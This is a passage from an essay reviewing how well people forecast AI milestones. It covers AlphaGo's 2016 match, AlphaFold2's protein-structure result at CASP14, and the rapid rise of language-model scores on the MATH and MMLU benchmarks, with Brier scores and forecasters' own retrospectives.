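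So hardware alone took the program from amateur to professional level, which helps explain why the trend was a poor guide. The trend came from programs that one or two people had written and run on modest machines, and it couldn't show what would happen when a rich company spent heavily on the problem. Brundage argues that forecasters should have allowed for that possibility. He doubts that a careful extrapolation would ever have predicted a wait of ten years or more, especially if it included the progress of 2015, though he admits that he hadn't checked what the trend would have predicted at each date.

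It is easier to agree with him now than it was before January 2016, when a forecaster would have had to guess whether any company would make such an effort. The preprint by Maddison and colleagues was probably the best public hint that one might.

### The weeks before the Lee Sedol match

After the Nature paper, forecasters had a much narrower question to answer, because they knew that AlphaGo could beat a professional and that the match against Lee was a few weeks away.

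Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He based this on its games against Fan Hui, and it was a reasonable forecast from that evidence. The version that played Fan in October was rated a little over 3,100, and Lee was rated around 3,500. A player rated 400 points lower should win about one game in eleven, and has less than a 1% chance of winning three or more out of five.

Anyone forecasting an AlphaGo victory therefore had to assume that the program would improve a great deal between October and March. Brundage thought it might. In his February post he plotted AlphaGo's rating against its computing power and extended the line from 2 seconds of thinking per move, the setting for the tests in DeepMind's paper, to the equivalent of about 5 minutes. The line reached roughly Lee's level. He was assuming that extra computing would keep helping as much as before, which he said might not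 be true. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the company was also improving the program in every way it could. Hassabis was clearly confident, and Brundage took this as further evidence because Hassabis could see how the new version did against the old one.

On 1 March, in a Facebook comment, he gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning the match. He also gave a 90% chance that whichever side won would do so 4–1 or 5–0. He repeated both numbers publicly on 12 March, after AlphaGo had won at least the first two games.

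The 65% forecast has a Brier score of 0.12, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Measured in bits, its gain over the 50% forecast is small, about 0.38. The 90% forecast was more unusual. If Brundage had thought the two players were about equal, he should have expected a close match fairly often. If one player had a 58% chance of winning each game, and so about a 65% chance of winning the match, a score of 4–1 or 5–0 to either side would happen only about 40% of the time. His two forecasts are consistent if he thought one player was probably much stronger but wasn't sure which, and the 4–1 result fits that view.

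Brundage doesn't claim much credit, since lots of people thought AlphaGo would win and he wasn't very confident himself. Lee understood Go far better than Brundage and could judge how well the program had played in October, but Brundage was trying to estimate how much better it would be by March. Knowing how neural networks improve with hardware was more useful for that than knowing how to play Go.

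Brundage made one more forecast about AlphaGo in January 2017. He was 90% confident that no human would beat anything very similar to the Seoul version in a five-game match, given similar hardware. Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo 3–0 that May. The match was only three games long, but Brundage reasonably counted his forecast as correct. It was among his better results in a year when his average score was only slightly better than chance.

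### What experts supposedly expected

Google said in its announcement that experts had predicted it would take at least another 10 years for a computer to beat an elite professional. A decade later, Google DeepMind (2026) still described the win as coming ten years before many experts thought possible. It is hard to find much careful forecasting behind these claims. Coulom had said "maybe ten years" and added that he didn't like making predictions. Big Think, summarizing the Wired article, wrote that experts predicted "at least 10 years", which changed one person's best guess into a minimum given by several experts.

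The result did surprise people in AI and Go. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, said "we did not expect this to happen so soon" in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (Conn, 2016). A member of the Go world told Scientific American that players had felt professional level was another 10 years or so away, and that he had expected Fan Hui to win. But both were describing earlier expectations after the event. Brundage wrote in February 2016 that he knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on when computers would master Go.

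A later story wrongly claims that AI researchers in a survey predicted a computer would beat humans at Go in 2027, only for this to happen almost immediately. An early version appeared in an undated InsideHook article, apparently from around the start of June 2017. The article dates the forecasts to 2015 and says the milestone "already happened last week", evidently meaning the match against Ke Jie.

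Grace and colleagues ran their 2016 survey between 3 May and 28 June, beginning seven weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee. Most respondents had presumably heard about the match. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, they were asked when a program would be able to defeat the best players while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". The question included the explanation that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee about 50,000 in his life. The 42 people who answered were therefore predicting when a program could learn Go from about 2,000 times fewer games than AlphaGo had played.

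Grace and colleagues report a combined 50% point of 17.6 years, around the end of 2033 or the beginning of 2034, not 2027. The separate medians from AI Impacts don't match 2027 either. When asked to name a year for each probability, the median respondent put the 50% point 8.5 years away, in late 2024 or early 2025. When asked to give a probability for each year, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance within 10 years and 25% within 20. The paper's abstract gives 2027 as the date for truck driving, so somebody may have copied the wrong number.

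The mistake may have started with an article in MIT Technology Review, which Business Insider reposted. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, a list of the coverage, notes that ZDNet correctly explained the condition about practice games, while a blog called Human Cusp presented Go as a case in which AI had overtaken humans much faster than researchers predicted.

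## Who expected protein structure prediction to be solved by 2020?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from the gene, but the shape is much harder to find. DeepMind (2020), the company behind AlphaGo, notes that laboratory methods can take years of work per protein and need equipment costing millions of dollars.

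Christian Anfinsen proposed in his acceptance speech for the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry that a protein's amino acid sequence should in theory fully determine its shape. If so, a program could work out the shape from the sequence alone. But *AI revolutions in biology* (2021) explains that trying every possible shape would take longer than the age of the universe, even for a small piece of protein.

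In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 came close to the accuracy of experiments for most of the proteins in a prediction contest, and the organisers called this a solution. A biologist who followed the field closely had published a projection two years earlier. Some people credited him with foreseeing the result, but he said he hadn't.

### How the contest works

The contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories supply proteins whose shapes they have determined, or soon will, but haven't published, so a program can't have memorised the answers. The organisers release only the sequences. CASP's *14th Community Wide Experiment* describes the 2020 round, in which about 100 research groups submitted tens of thousands of models between May and mid-September. Independent assessors then compared the models with the experimental shapes.

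The main measure of accuracy is GDT_TS, where GDT stands for global distance test. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one as closely as possible and count how many amino acids end up near their correct positions. They do this with four definitions of "near". With the cut-offs that VIB's *Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* lists, the score is

(P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

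where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the correct position, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a typical atom.) If a model has 30% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 50% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores 65.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who builds prediction programs, gives a rough guide to these scores in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score around 20, models with roughly the right overall arrangement about 50, and models with an accurate arrangement about 70. To score above 90, a model must also get the small details right, including the side chains that stick out from the main chain. Blopig (2020), an Oxford research group's blog, gives a similar scale, with about 60 for a correct fold.

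The most informative scores are for the hardest proteins, where a program can't use the known shape of a similar protein as a template.

| Contest | Best score on the hardest proteins | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| CASP12 (2016) | about 40 | |
| CASP13 (2018) | about 58 (AlphaFold) | 18 |
| CASP14 (2020) | 87 (AlphaFold2) | 29 |

The gains are approximate, partly because each contest uses new proteins. The scores also aren't the same kind of measure. In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, the blogger automatic-ally (2018) read the average scores for 2016 and 2018 off a graph by AlQuraishi, while the 2020 score is the median that DeepMind reported. AlphaFold2's median across all the proteins in the 2020 contest, hard and easy, was 92.4.

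### What "solved" meant

AlQuraishi reports that AlphaFold2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets in 2020, whereas the first AlphaFold did so for about a third of the targets in 2018. Only five of AlphaFold2's 93 predictions scored below 70. The organisers found that the 2020 proteins were harder than those in the previous few contests, although AlQuraishi had worried that they might have been easier.

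Evidence also came from outside the scoring. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, had spent more than a decade failing to work out the last part of a protein's structure from his X-ray data. He told Fortune (2020) that with AlphaFold2's predictions he did it in half an hour.

*Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)-Round XIV*, by the contest's organisers, describes the results as a solution to the classical problem "at least for single proteins". John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in late 2020 that the problem was solved "in some sense", according to Nature's *After AlphaFold*.

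AlQuraishi also accepted the word "solved", by which he meant that more than 90% of the time, AlphaFold2 could predict the most stable shape of an ordinary single protein to within 3 or 4 ångströms if it had a list of related sequences. It did not yet handle complexes, in which several chains fit together. Many proteins switch between shapes, and it wasn't designed to predict every shape. It also didn't show how a protein folds, step by step.

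These exclusions make older forecasts hard to judge. In a 2007 article, Ken Dill and colleagues asked when the protein folding problem would be solved. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* describes Dill's problem as having three parts: the physical forces that favour one shape, the route by which a protein reaches that shape so quickly, and the prediction of the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold2 dealt only with prediction, so a 2007 forecast of 2020 would have been right about that part and wrong about the other two.

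### Expectations in the field

It is hard to find a date that anyone in the field committed to before 2018. Crow's *Go with the fold*, an article evidently written before the 2020 result, says progress had been so slow that the organisers were close to abandoning the contest before 2014, when David Baker's group did unexpectedly well. It also says that some researchers by then thought the problem could be solved "pretty soon", which may have meant two years or fifteen.

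In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers of the 2018 contest (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) described "dramatic progress" on proteins without templates. They were describing past results, and no dated forecast by them seems to be on record.

After the advance, people recalled expecting it to take much longer. DeepMind's announcement included a comment that it had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. *AI revolutions in biology* describes it as something "most of us did not expect to happen in our lifetimes". Given the years of stagnation, these recollections may well be accurate, but, like the claim that experts expected Go to take another ten years, they aren't backed by forecasts that anyone can look up.

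There is no survey median to compare them with either, since none of the 32 narrow tasks in Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey involved proteins. No forecasting platform seems to have asked how well programs would do at CASP14. Metaculus has a question on whether there will be a breakthrough in accurately predicting protein structure before 2031. It was still unresolved and stood at 99% after the 2022 contest, but that figure doesn't show what users expected before November 2020.

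### What the papers showed by 2018

Readers of the papers had good reasons to expect progress. The improvement came from comparing related proteins. Humans, mice and yeast often have versions of the same protein, with nearly the same shape but somewhat different sequences. A program lines up many versions and looks for pairs of positions that tend to change together. For example, if a large amino acid replaces a small one, a smaller one may have to replace its neighbour for the protein to keep its shape. Two positions that change together are probably in contact in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. With enough of these contacts, a program can work out a shape that fits them.

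AlQuraishi recounted the history in a December 2018 blog essay, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. Accuracy on the hardest proteins had barely changed in the ten years before 2012. Academic groups then began to predict contacts successfully from the sequences of related proteins. This helped only a little at the 2014 contest, because most of the hard proteins that year had few known relatives, but it helped much more in 2016.

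At about the same time, Jinbo Xu's group started using deep neural networks to refine the predicted contacts. The networks were the same general type as ResNet, which won the 2015 ImageNet contest. They processed the whole grid of possible pairs at once, so evidence about one pair could correct a mistake about another. AlQuraishi later called Xu's 2016 paper the closest thing his field had had to an "ImageNet moment".

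A few weeks before the 2018 results came out, Xu posted a preprint describing a network that estimated the distance between two amino acids. Earlier programs had predicted contacts, meaning whether the two were within about 8 ångströms of each other. Distances are much more useful for working out a protein's shape. AlQuraishi recalls that some researchers were saying Xu would win the contest.

They were right about the method, but they expected a different team to win. DeepMind's AlphaFold won, and it also predicted distances, an idea DeepMind seems to have had independently. Senior, Evans and colleagues explain in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* that predicted distances guided all three systems DeepMind entered. Xu's program kept only the most likely distance for each pair. AlphaFold kept the whole range of probabilities and converted it into a smooth function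 that was lowest where the distances were most plausible. It then adjusted the protein's shape little by little to lower the function's value.

By the end of 2018, more gains were clearly available. Yang Zhang's group had come second using the old yes-or-no contact predictions and very good folding software, while Xu had better distance predictions and simpler software. AlQuraishi thought combining their strengths might add half a contest's usual progress. He also guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from simple ideas that academic groups could quickly adopt. That part of his forecast held up, since the organisers reported that other groups also improved substantially in 2020.

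The method still had a serious weakness because it relied on related sequences, and some proteins have hardly any. Foldit, a computer game in which players fold proteins, published a post about the first AlphaFold, titled *AlphaFold*. The post said that the program often struggled with such proteins and described the problem as "still far from" solved. This was a fair description of the technology at the time.

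### AlQuraishi's projection

AlQuraishi calculated that AlphaFold's gain in 2018 was about 1.8 times the recent average. He wrote that if the trend, adjusted for AlphaFold, continued, the average score would reach about 85 after perhaps two more contests, at CASP15 in 2022. The problem of predicting a protein's overall shape would then be solved.

But he warned that there was "no real reason to believe" that the trend would continue, at least without new conceptual breakthroughs. On a stricter version of the score, which matters more for most practical uses, the programs were much further from a solution. He also suspected that people had left the 2018 meeting a bit too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event and its excellent engineering might not produce the same benefit again.

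Other ways of extending the trend give similar results. AlphaFold's gain of 18 points was 1.8 times the usual rate, which was therefore about 10 points per contest. Starting from 58, the usual rate would have given 68 in 2020 and 78 in 2022. If AlphaFold's gain had repeated each time, the score would have been 76 in 2020 and 94 in 2022. The blogger automatic-ally did this second calculation in December 2018 and concluded that only about two more such gains were left before a perfect score. AlQuraishi's 85 is between the two scores for 2022, and a straight line to it from 58 passes through about 72 in 2020.

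The actual score in 2020 was 87. By this measure, AlQuraishi's projection was two years too late, a small error for a forecast of this kind. People on Twitter understandably quoted the essay and said he had been right.

He disagreed emphatically. In his December 2020 essay, he wrote that in 2018 he had expected programs to get the overall shapes right by 2022, with a median score of 70 to 90 across the contest, but not the details until the late 2020s, with scores above 90 for most proteins. DeepMind did both in 2020. He had also expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and AlphaFold2's was 1.6. He might even have said that such accuracy was impossible without simulating the physics.

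Some of this comes from AlQuraishi's memory. He acknowledges that the 2018 essay never gave the late-2020s date, and "70 to 90" is looser than the 85 he did write down. But people who misremember their forecasts usually make themselves look better, and he was turning down credit that others offered him, so his account is probably honest.

He made his last guess shortly before the results were public, when he heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved. He assumed this meant a median score of about 80, or four years of progress in two. A few days later he learned that the median was 92.4, about 12 points above his guess, even though he knew the field very well and had expected an extraordinary announcement.

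### Could anyone have foreseen the size of the jump?

AlQuraishi's projection was about right for everyone except DeepMind, which did much better. He notes that the second-best group in 2020 had roughly the 4-ångström error he had expected by 2022. Go was similar, in that DeepMind did much better than a trend that fit the rest of the field.

AlQuraishi's reasons for caution in 2018 were sensible, but one of them looks weaker in hindsight. He argued that waiting wouldn't help because the networks needed protein structures to learn from, and new ones were not appearing at an increasing rate. Figures in an essay on Metaculus partly contradict this, since laboratories deposited 2,938 structures in the main public database in 2000 and 15,436 in 2020. He may have meant structures unlike any already known. Either way, AlphaFold2 made its gains mostly by using the data better. Karpathy had made a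 similar mistake about CIFAR-10 in 2011, when he took the limited number of training images as a limit on accuracy. AlQuraishi was more careful because he allowed for new ideas, though he couldn't say when they would come.

Some of the ideas behind AlphaFold2 were already public. In the first AlphaFold, a neural network predicted distances and a separate procedure turned them into a shape. AlphaFold2 was "end-to-end", meaning that a single system went from the sequences to the finished shape, so training could adjust every part of it to improve the result. AlQuraishi himself had published the first end-to-end program for protein structures, and John Ingraham and colleagues had developed another at about the same time.

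Neither could compete with the leading programs, though, partly because they used much less evolutionary data from related proteins. AlQuraishi's program did not do very well at the 2018 contest, and other researchers had objected to the whole approach. A reader in 2018 would have seen an elegant idea with poor results, and to forecast AlphaFold2 would have had to guess that the idea would work very well once somebody combined it with full evolutionary data.

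The other major change was in how the program used that data. Earlier programs reduced the related sequences to a table of which positions changed together. AlphaFold2 kept the sequences themselves and used attention, a technique that lets a network learn which parts of its input to weight most heavily. It made a rough prediction, used it to reweight the sequences, and then predicted again, many times over. As a result, it did well even on proteins with few known relatives, which had been the first AlphaFold's main weakness. AlQuraishi knew of simpler precedents for this approach in the literature, but none that had worked nearly as well.

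Outsiders couldn't fully explain the result even after they had seen it. AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's talk at the 2020 meeting contained almost no detail, and he had to guess how the program worked. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi could review the method properly, in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021), only the following summer, after DeepMind had published its paper. If the best-informed outsiders couldn't reconstruct AlphaFold2 in December 2020, nobody outside DeepMind could have inferred its accuracy from the papers available in 2018.

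The one public hint about DeepMind itself was that AlphaGo, which already led its field, had improved enormously in the five months between its matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. A forecaster who gave this a lot of weight might have doubted that the 2018 gain was a one-off. That would have justified a forecast above 72 for 2020, perhaps 76 or 80, but hardly 87.

Close reading therefore indicated the direction of progress and gave a date for predicting overall shapes that was only two years late. It did not indicate when programs would get the details right, the achievement that led most people to call the problem solved.

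### Forecasts made after the surprise

AlQuraishi made a new prediction in his 2020 essay, and it has done better. He argued that several of the remaining problems, including complexes, were now matters of engineering, meaning that specialists knew what work was needed, though it might be a great deal. At the 2022 contest, the success rate for complexes was 90%, up from 31% in 2020, according to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*. He gave no date, so this result doesn't show that he foresaw how fast progress would be. He was less confident about the process of folding than he had been about shapes in 2018, and wrote that a solution might take 5, 10 or 100 years.

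Metaculus users did worse. In December 2021 the site asked whether DeepMind or another company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, would win the general category for protein structure prediction at CASP15. Users gave this a 90% chance, but it didn't happen. The gain in predicting protein complexes came largely from other teams that had built DeepMind's published methods into their own programs.

The Metaculus essay with the database figures put the chance at 40%. Its author thought an Alphabet company would probably win if it entered, but gave only even odds that one would enter, since DeepMind had already had its publicity and might prefer to work on drugs. The Brier scores are 0.81 for the community and 0.16 for the essay. The technical papers could not have settled this question, because it depended mostly on what the company wanted to do next.

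## Who predicted the rapid rise on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks?

Hardly anyone had asked a group of forecasters a precise question with a deadline before the image, Go and protein milestones. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, did so for MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks for language models, which are the neural networks behind chatbots and learn by predicting text. He asked forecasters to predict the best score any model would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first results were well above the forecasts, and Steinhardt then began to publish his own.

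### What the benchmarks measure

MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. In one, you count the different pairs of marbles you can choose from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. (The answer is 7.) The model has to write the answer itself, and a program compares it with the official one, so guessing rarely works. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave 20 problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40% right and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%, while the best language model got 6.9%.

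MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Many come from practice papers for real exams. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) reported in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%. They estimated expert level at 89.8%, roughly what a very good candidate would score in each subject, though they had to guess that figure for some exams.

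Steinhardt was a co-author of both papers, so he knew the benchmarks as well as anyone did.

### The first round

The contest ran on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts. It had two questions about language models, two about computer vision and two about how much computing power countries and companies were using. The prizes totaled $30,000 over four years, but only $3,000 was for 2022. Between 60 and 70 people forecast each benchmark, so the average reward for a 2022 forecast was probably less than $10.

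| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 blog post from Planned Obsolescence, adds that the forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

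The CIFAR-10 result was the only one below the forecast. This version of the benchmark measures robustness, the share of photographs that the network still labels correctly after an attacker makes tiny changes to each one to fool it. Steinhardt found the combination worrying because abilities were improving faster than expected while a safety property was improving more slowly. The result also means that the forecasters did not underestimate progress on every benchmark.

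### How Minerva reached 50%

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022). The researchers built Minerva by training PaLM, an existing general model, further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, keeping the formulas that the usual cleaning of web text often removes. They showed the model four worked examples before each problem so that it would write out its reasoning step by step. They also had it solve each problem 64 times and took the most common final answer. This helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so the wrong answers rarely agree.

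PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH. After the extra training that turned it into Minerva, it scored 33.6% with one attempt per problem and 50.3% with voting. A smaller Minerva, about a third the size of GPT-3, scored 43.4% with voting, so the jump didn't depend on an enormous model.

Hendrycks and colleagues did not predict the rapid rise in the paper that introduced MATH. They compared models of different sizes and extrapolated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, when GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹². They concluded that progress would probably require new algorithms, not just bigger models. In a sense they were right, but the new methods took only 15 months to arrive. They also found that models did worse when writing out their steps before answering. Anyone who read the paper carefully in 2021 would have had reason to expect slow progress and to dismiss one of the techniques that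 later worked.

By the spring of 2022, a close reader had better evidence. Other researchers had already tested PaLM with step-by-step reasoning and voting among several answers on GSM8K, a benchmark of easier word problems. It scored 74.4%, compared with 56.5% with single answers. A close reader could reasonably have expected these methods to help on MATH too. But the contest's forecasts for 2022 were made in August 2021, before those papers came out.

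### What one day changed

Steinhardt says Minerva appeared on the day the question resolved, while Planned Obsolescence dates it to 29 June, one day before the deadline. Minerva's score made the forecast of 12.7% nearly 38 points too low. If Minerva had been released slightly later, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high, because the best published score until then was 6.9%.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, a model that OpenAI already offered to the public. It scored 19.1%, a result they reported only in the Minerva paper. If somebody had published the same test a month earlier, the forecast would have been about 6 points too low even without Minerva.

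So the size of the miss in 2022 was partly due to chance timing, but a later release of Minerva would only have postponed the miss. The same forecasters expected scores on MATH of 21% in June 2023, 31% in June 2024 and 52% in June 2025, and Minerva came within two points of the 2025 figure three years early.

### Skilled forecasters who also missed it

Eli Lifland's forecasts help check whether the Hypermind crowd did poorly because it lacked skill or didn't try very hard for less than $10. He was one of the most successful forecasters on several platforms, ranking first on the overall leaderboard at INFER and ninth at Metaculus. He also entered Steinhardt's contest and published his forecasts. On MATH, the result was even further outside his range than outside the crowd's.

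Lifland gives two reasons in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022* (Lifland, 2022). He had underestimated how many easy improvements were available after GPT-3 drew so many people to language models. He had also paid too little attention to how quickly scores usually rise on new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, for example, models passed human performance in about a year and a half. The AI researcher Owain Evans had suggested another example, LAMBADA, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Evans thought even a score of 80% on MATH had deserved more than a 5% chance, though he acknowledged he was saying so in hindsight.

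Two of Lifland's forecasts were far off, but he still finished 70th of 146 in the contest's first year, slightly better than average, because nearly everyone else had missed too.

Hypermind's software was partly to blame, because it limited how wide a forecast could be. The crowd's range for MATH in June 2025 ran only from about 40% to 60%, and the software may have caused some of that narrowness. Lifland complained about the limit in his notes on MMLU, and he later estimated a 40% chance that it had caused the result to fall outside his 90% range. On MATH he hadn't used all the width available, and he thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even with better software.

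Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Lifland belonged to, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. He chose the group for its good record and its interest in AI. Samotsvety gave about a 75% chance that the best score in 2026 would still be below the 50.3% that Minerva reached. Its members were experienced, comparatively well paid and free to draw any distribution, so the flaws of the Hypermind contest can't explain their miss.

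### Would AI researchers have done better?

Steinhardt thinks that typical machine learning researchers would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He expected less progress than the forecasters did. When he saw their forecast of 52% for 2025, he wrote that he wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%. He believed he was more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues, and some of his students said "much more" optimistic. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

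This is weak evidence, since it consists of one researcher's account of his own surprise, his impression of his colleagues and a remark from somebody he doesn't name. None of those colleagues seems to have recorded a numerical forecast. Steinhardt recognised the problem and invited researchers to publish forecasts for the following year, as he did himself.

### Adding up the likely gains

Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, describes an hour-long meeting in which he and his research group listed what might raise the scores by June 2023 and looked up the relevant papers. For MATH, the largest items were:

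- Better ways to choose among a model's answers. Minerva used a simple vote, but the smaller version produced a correct solution somewhere in its 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems. A better method could easily add 8 points, and up to 25.
- Further training on mathematics, which might add about 5 points. Minerva had not even gone through its mathematical texts once.
- A better-trained base model. DeepMind's Chinchilla had shown that PaLM had learned from too little text for its size, and that correcting this was worth about as much as making the model four times bigger. Going from the smaller Minerva to the largest, 8.7 times bigger, had added about 7 points. Steinhardt therefore guessed 4 points for this, if anyone paid for it.
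- Better step-by-step reasoning, for 3 to 5 points and possibly 10.

He didn't expect all of these to happen. He thought that if a large company made a serious attempt, the median gain would be 21 points, which would bring the score to about 71%.

He got almost the same forecast by extrapolating the past trend. The best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since MATH came out, and another year at that rate would have brought it to 85%. Because scores on other benchmarks had usually jumped early and then slowed, he assumed 60% of the earlier rate and again got 71%.

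He also allowed for the possibility that nothing much would happen. He counted six leading language models since the beginning of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models appear at random at that rate, the chance of a year with none is e^(−1.7), or about 18%. By a similar calculation, the chance of a year with no major work on mathematics was 33%. If the two were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. But they are probably correlated, and a new model's makers might not test it on MATH, so he raised his estimate to 12%.

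This gave him a median of 71%. He then noticed that the Metaculus median was 74% and moved his own up to 73%.

His MMLU forecast relied more on the trend, but it also contains the clearest example of what someone could learn by comparing papers. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5% overall. On the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57, it scored 54.9% and Minerva scored 75.0%. A single model with both strengths would gain

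(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 ≈ 6.7 points

and score 74.2%. No new idea was necessary, although somebody would have had to train the model, and he gave that a 65% chance. The Hypermind median for June 2023 was then 72.5%, and Steinhardt wrote that it seemed too low. He chose 82% for his own median.

### The second round

In June 2023, the best MATH score was 69.6%, and the best MMLU score was GPT-4's 86.4%. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that these scores fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so he had slightly overestimated MATH and slightly underestimated MMLU.

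These are good results, though two results near the middle of a distribution don't prove much. Steinhardt's range for MATH was wide, with the 10th percentile at 55% and the 90th at 90%, and outcomes usually land well inside a range like that. The MATH figure also depended on his own ruling, which he had admitted in advance was "a bit sketchy". The record came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper that also described a better way to choose among solutions. Steinhardt excluded that method because its training had used data that the rules didn't allow. It would have added about 10 points, which would have put the result at roughly his 70th percentile. His forecast looks fine either way, but with those points it would have been too low on both benchmarks, instead of too high on MATH and too low on MMLU.

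Metaculus did slightly better, in his judgment. Its forecasts were close to his but a little higher on both benchmarks, which hurt on MATH and helped more on MMLU. The two records are not fully independent, because he had adjusted his MATH forecast towards the Metaculus median. (In this case the adjustment moved him further from the result.)

Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH. Their July median was 64.1%, about 5 points too low, and the result fell within their range, which was narrower than Steinhardt's. On MMLU they missed badly again. Their July median was 14 points too low, and the result was far outside their final range when forecasting closed on 14 August. Steinhardt had publicly argued four weeks before the close that their median was too low. Google's Flan-PaLM passed that median in October 2022 with 75.2%, eight months before the deadline.

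One participant suggested two reasons: the traders on Hypermind were probably less well informed, and the site displayed current scores, which may have anchored people who knew little about the subject. He had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

It is less clear that reading the papers worked better than simply extrapolating past trends. Steinhardt estimated that MMLU scores had been rising 1.2 points a month. Adding twelve months of that to 67.5% gives 81.9%, almost equal to his median forecast. But the unadjusted trend for MATH gave 85%, about 15 points too high. Someone relying on trends alone would have needed to know that the MATH trend was about to slow and the MMLU trend wasn't. Steinhardt was only partly right about this, because he expected both to slow. He expected MMLU to slow less, to 75% of its earlier rate, since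 MATH had just had its first big jump and MMLU had been improving more steadily.

### Did he get the reasons right?

A forecast can be accurate by luck, so Steinhardt also checked whether the gains on MATH had come from the sources he expected. He put the total gain at 18 points, although the two scores differ by 19.3 points.

| Source of change | What he expected in 2022 | His estimate of what happened |
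|---|---|---|
| Better balance between model size and training text | 4 points, if anyone did it | +4 |
| Larger model | about 2 points, if anyone did it | +5 |
| More training text | not considered | +2 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5 points, possibly 10 | +8 |
| Further training on mathematics | about 5 points from doing more | −1 from doing less |
| Better choice among answers | 8 points, up to 25 | 0 (excluded) |

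He had foreseen most of the general causes. But he missed that larger models are usually trained on more text as well, and he hadn't considered that a new record-holder might be worse than Minerva in some respect. For example, OpenAI used about 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for its mathematical training, while Minerva used 26 billion.

The 8 points for reasoning were only partly what Steinhardt had in mind. He had imagined better prompts, which change how a model works when given a problem. OpenAI instead had its model write solutions to the practice problems, kept those with correct final answers and trained the model on them. The paper describes this step as a way to teach a consistent format, but Steinhardt suspected that it also improved accuracy, because a similar technique had raised another model's score on GSM8K from 74% to 82%.

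Steinhardt couldn't measure any of the effects in the last column because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training details. He estimated several of them with the same rules of thumb he had used for the forecast. For instance, the 4 points for a better-balanced model match his expectation because they are essentially the same guess. The table is therefore better evidence that he named the right kinds of improvement than that he judged their sizes correctly.

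His reasoning on MMLU is easier to check. He said most of the gain would come from general improvements to language models rather than from work aimed at the benchmark. GPT-4 reached 86.4% without special training for MMLU, with five example questions in its prompt.

### Formal forecasts and hallway opinions

After the first round, Steinhardt thought AI experts were even worse than generalists at forecasting benchmarks. He changed his mind after the second, because he had done well himself and the AI experts in a 2022 tournament appeared to have done well too. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later confirmed that those experts had given higher probabilities than superforecasters did to the eventual outcomes on MATH and MMLU.

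He offers two explanations: experts who volunteer a forecast are probably better at forecasting than those who don't, and they put in more effort. The expert opinions he had in mind in 2022 came from hallway conversations, where nobody has to choose a number or look anything up. In 2023 he was judging written probability distributions, some with a small amount of money at stake. He concludes that people should trust experts' formal forecasts more than their casual remarks, and that experts could become accurate with some training and the right incentives.

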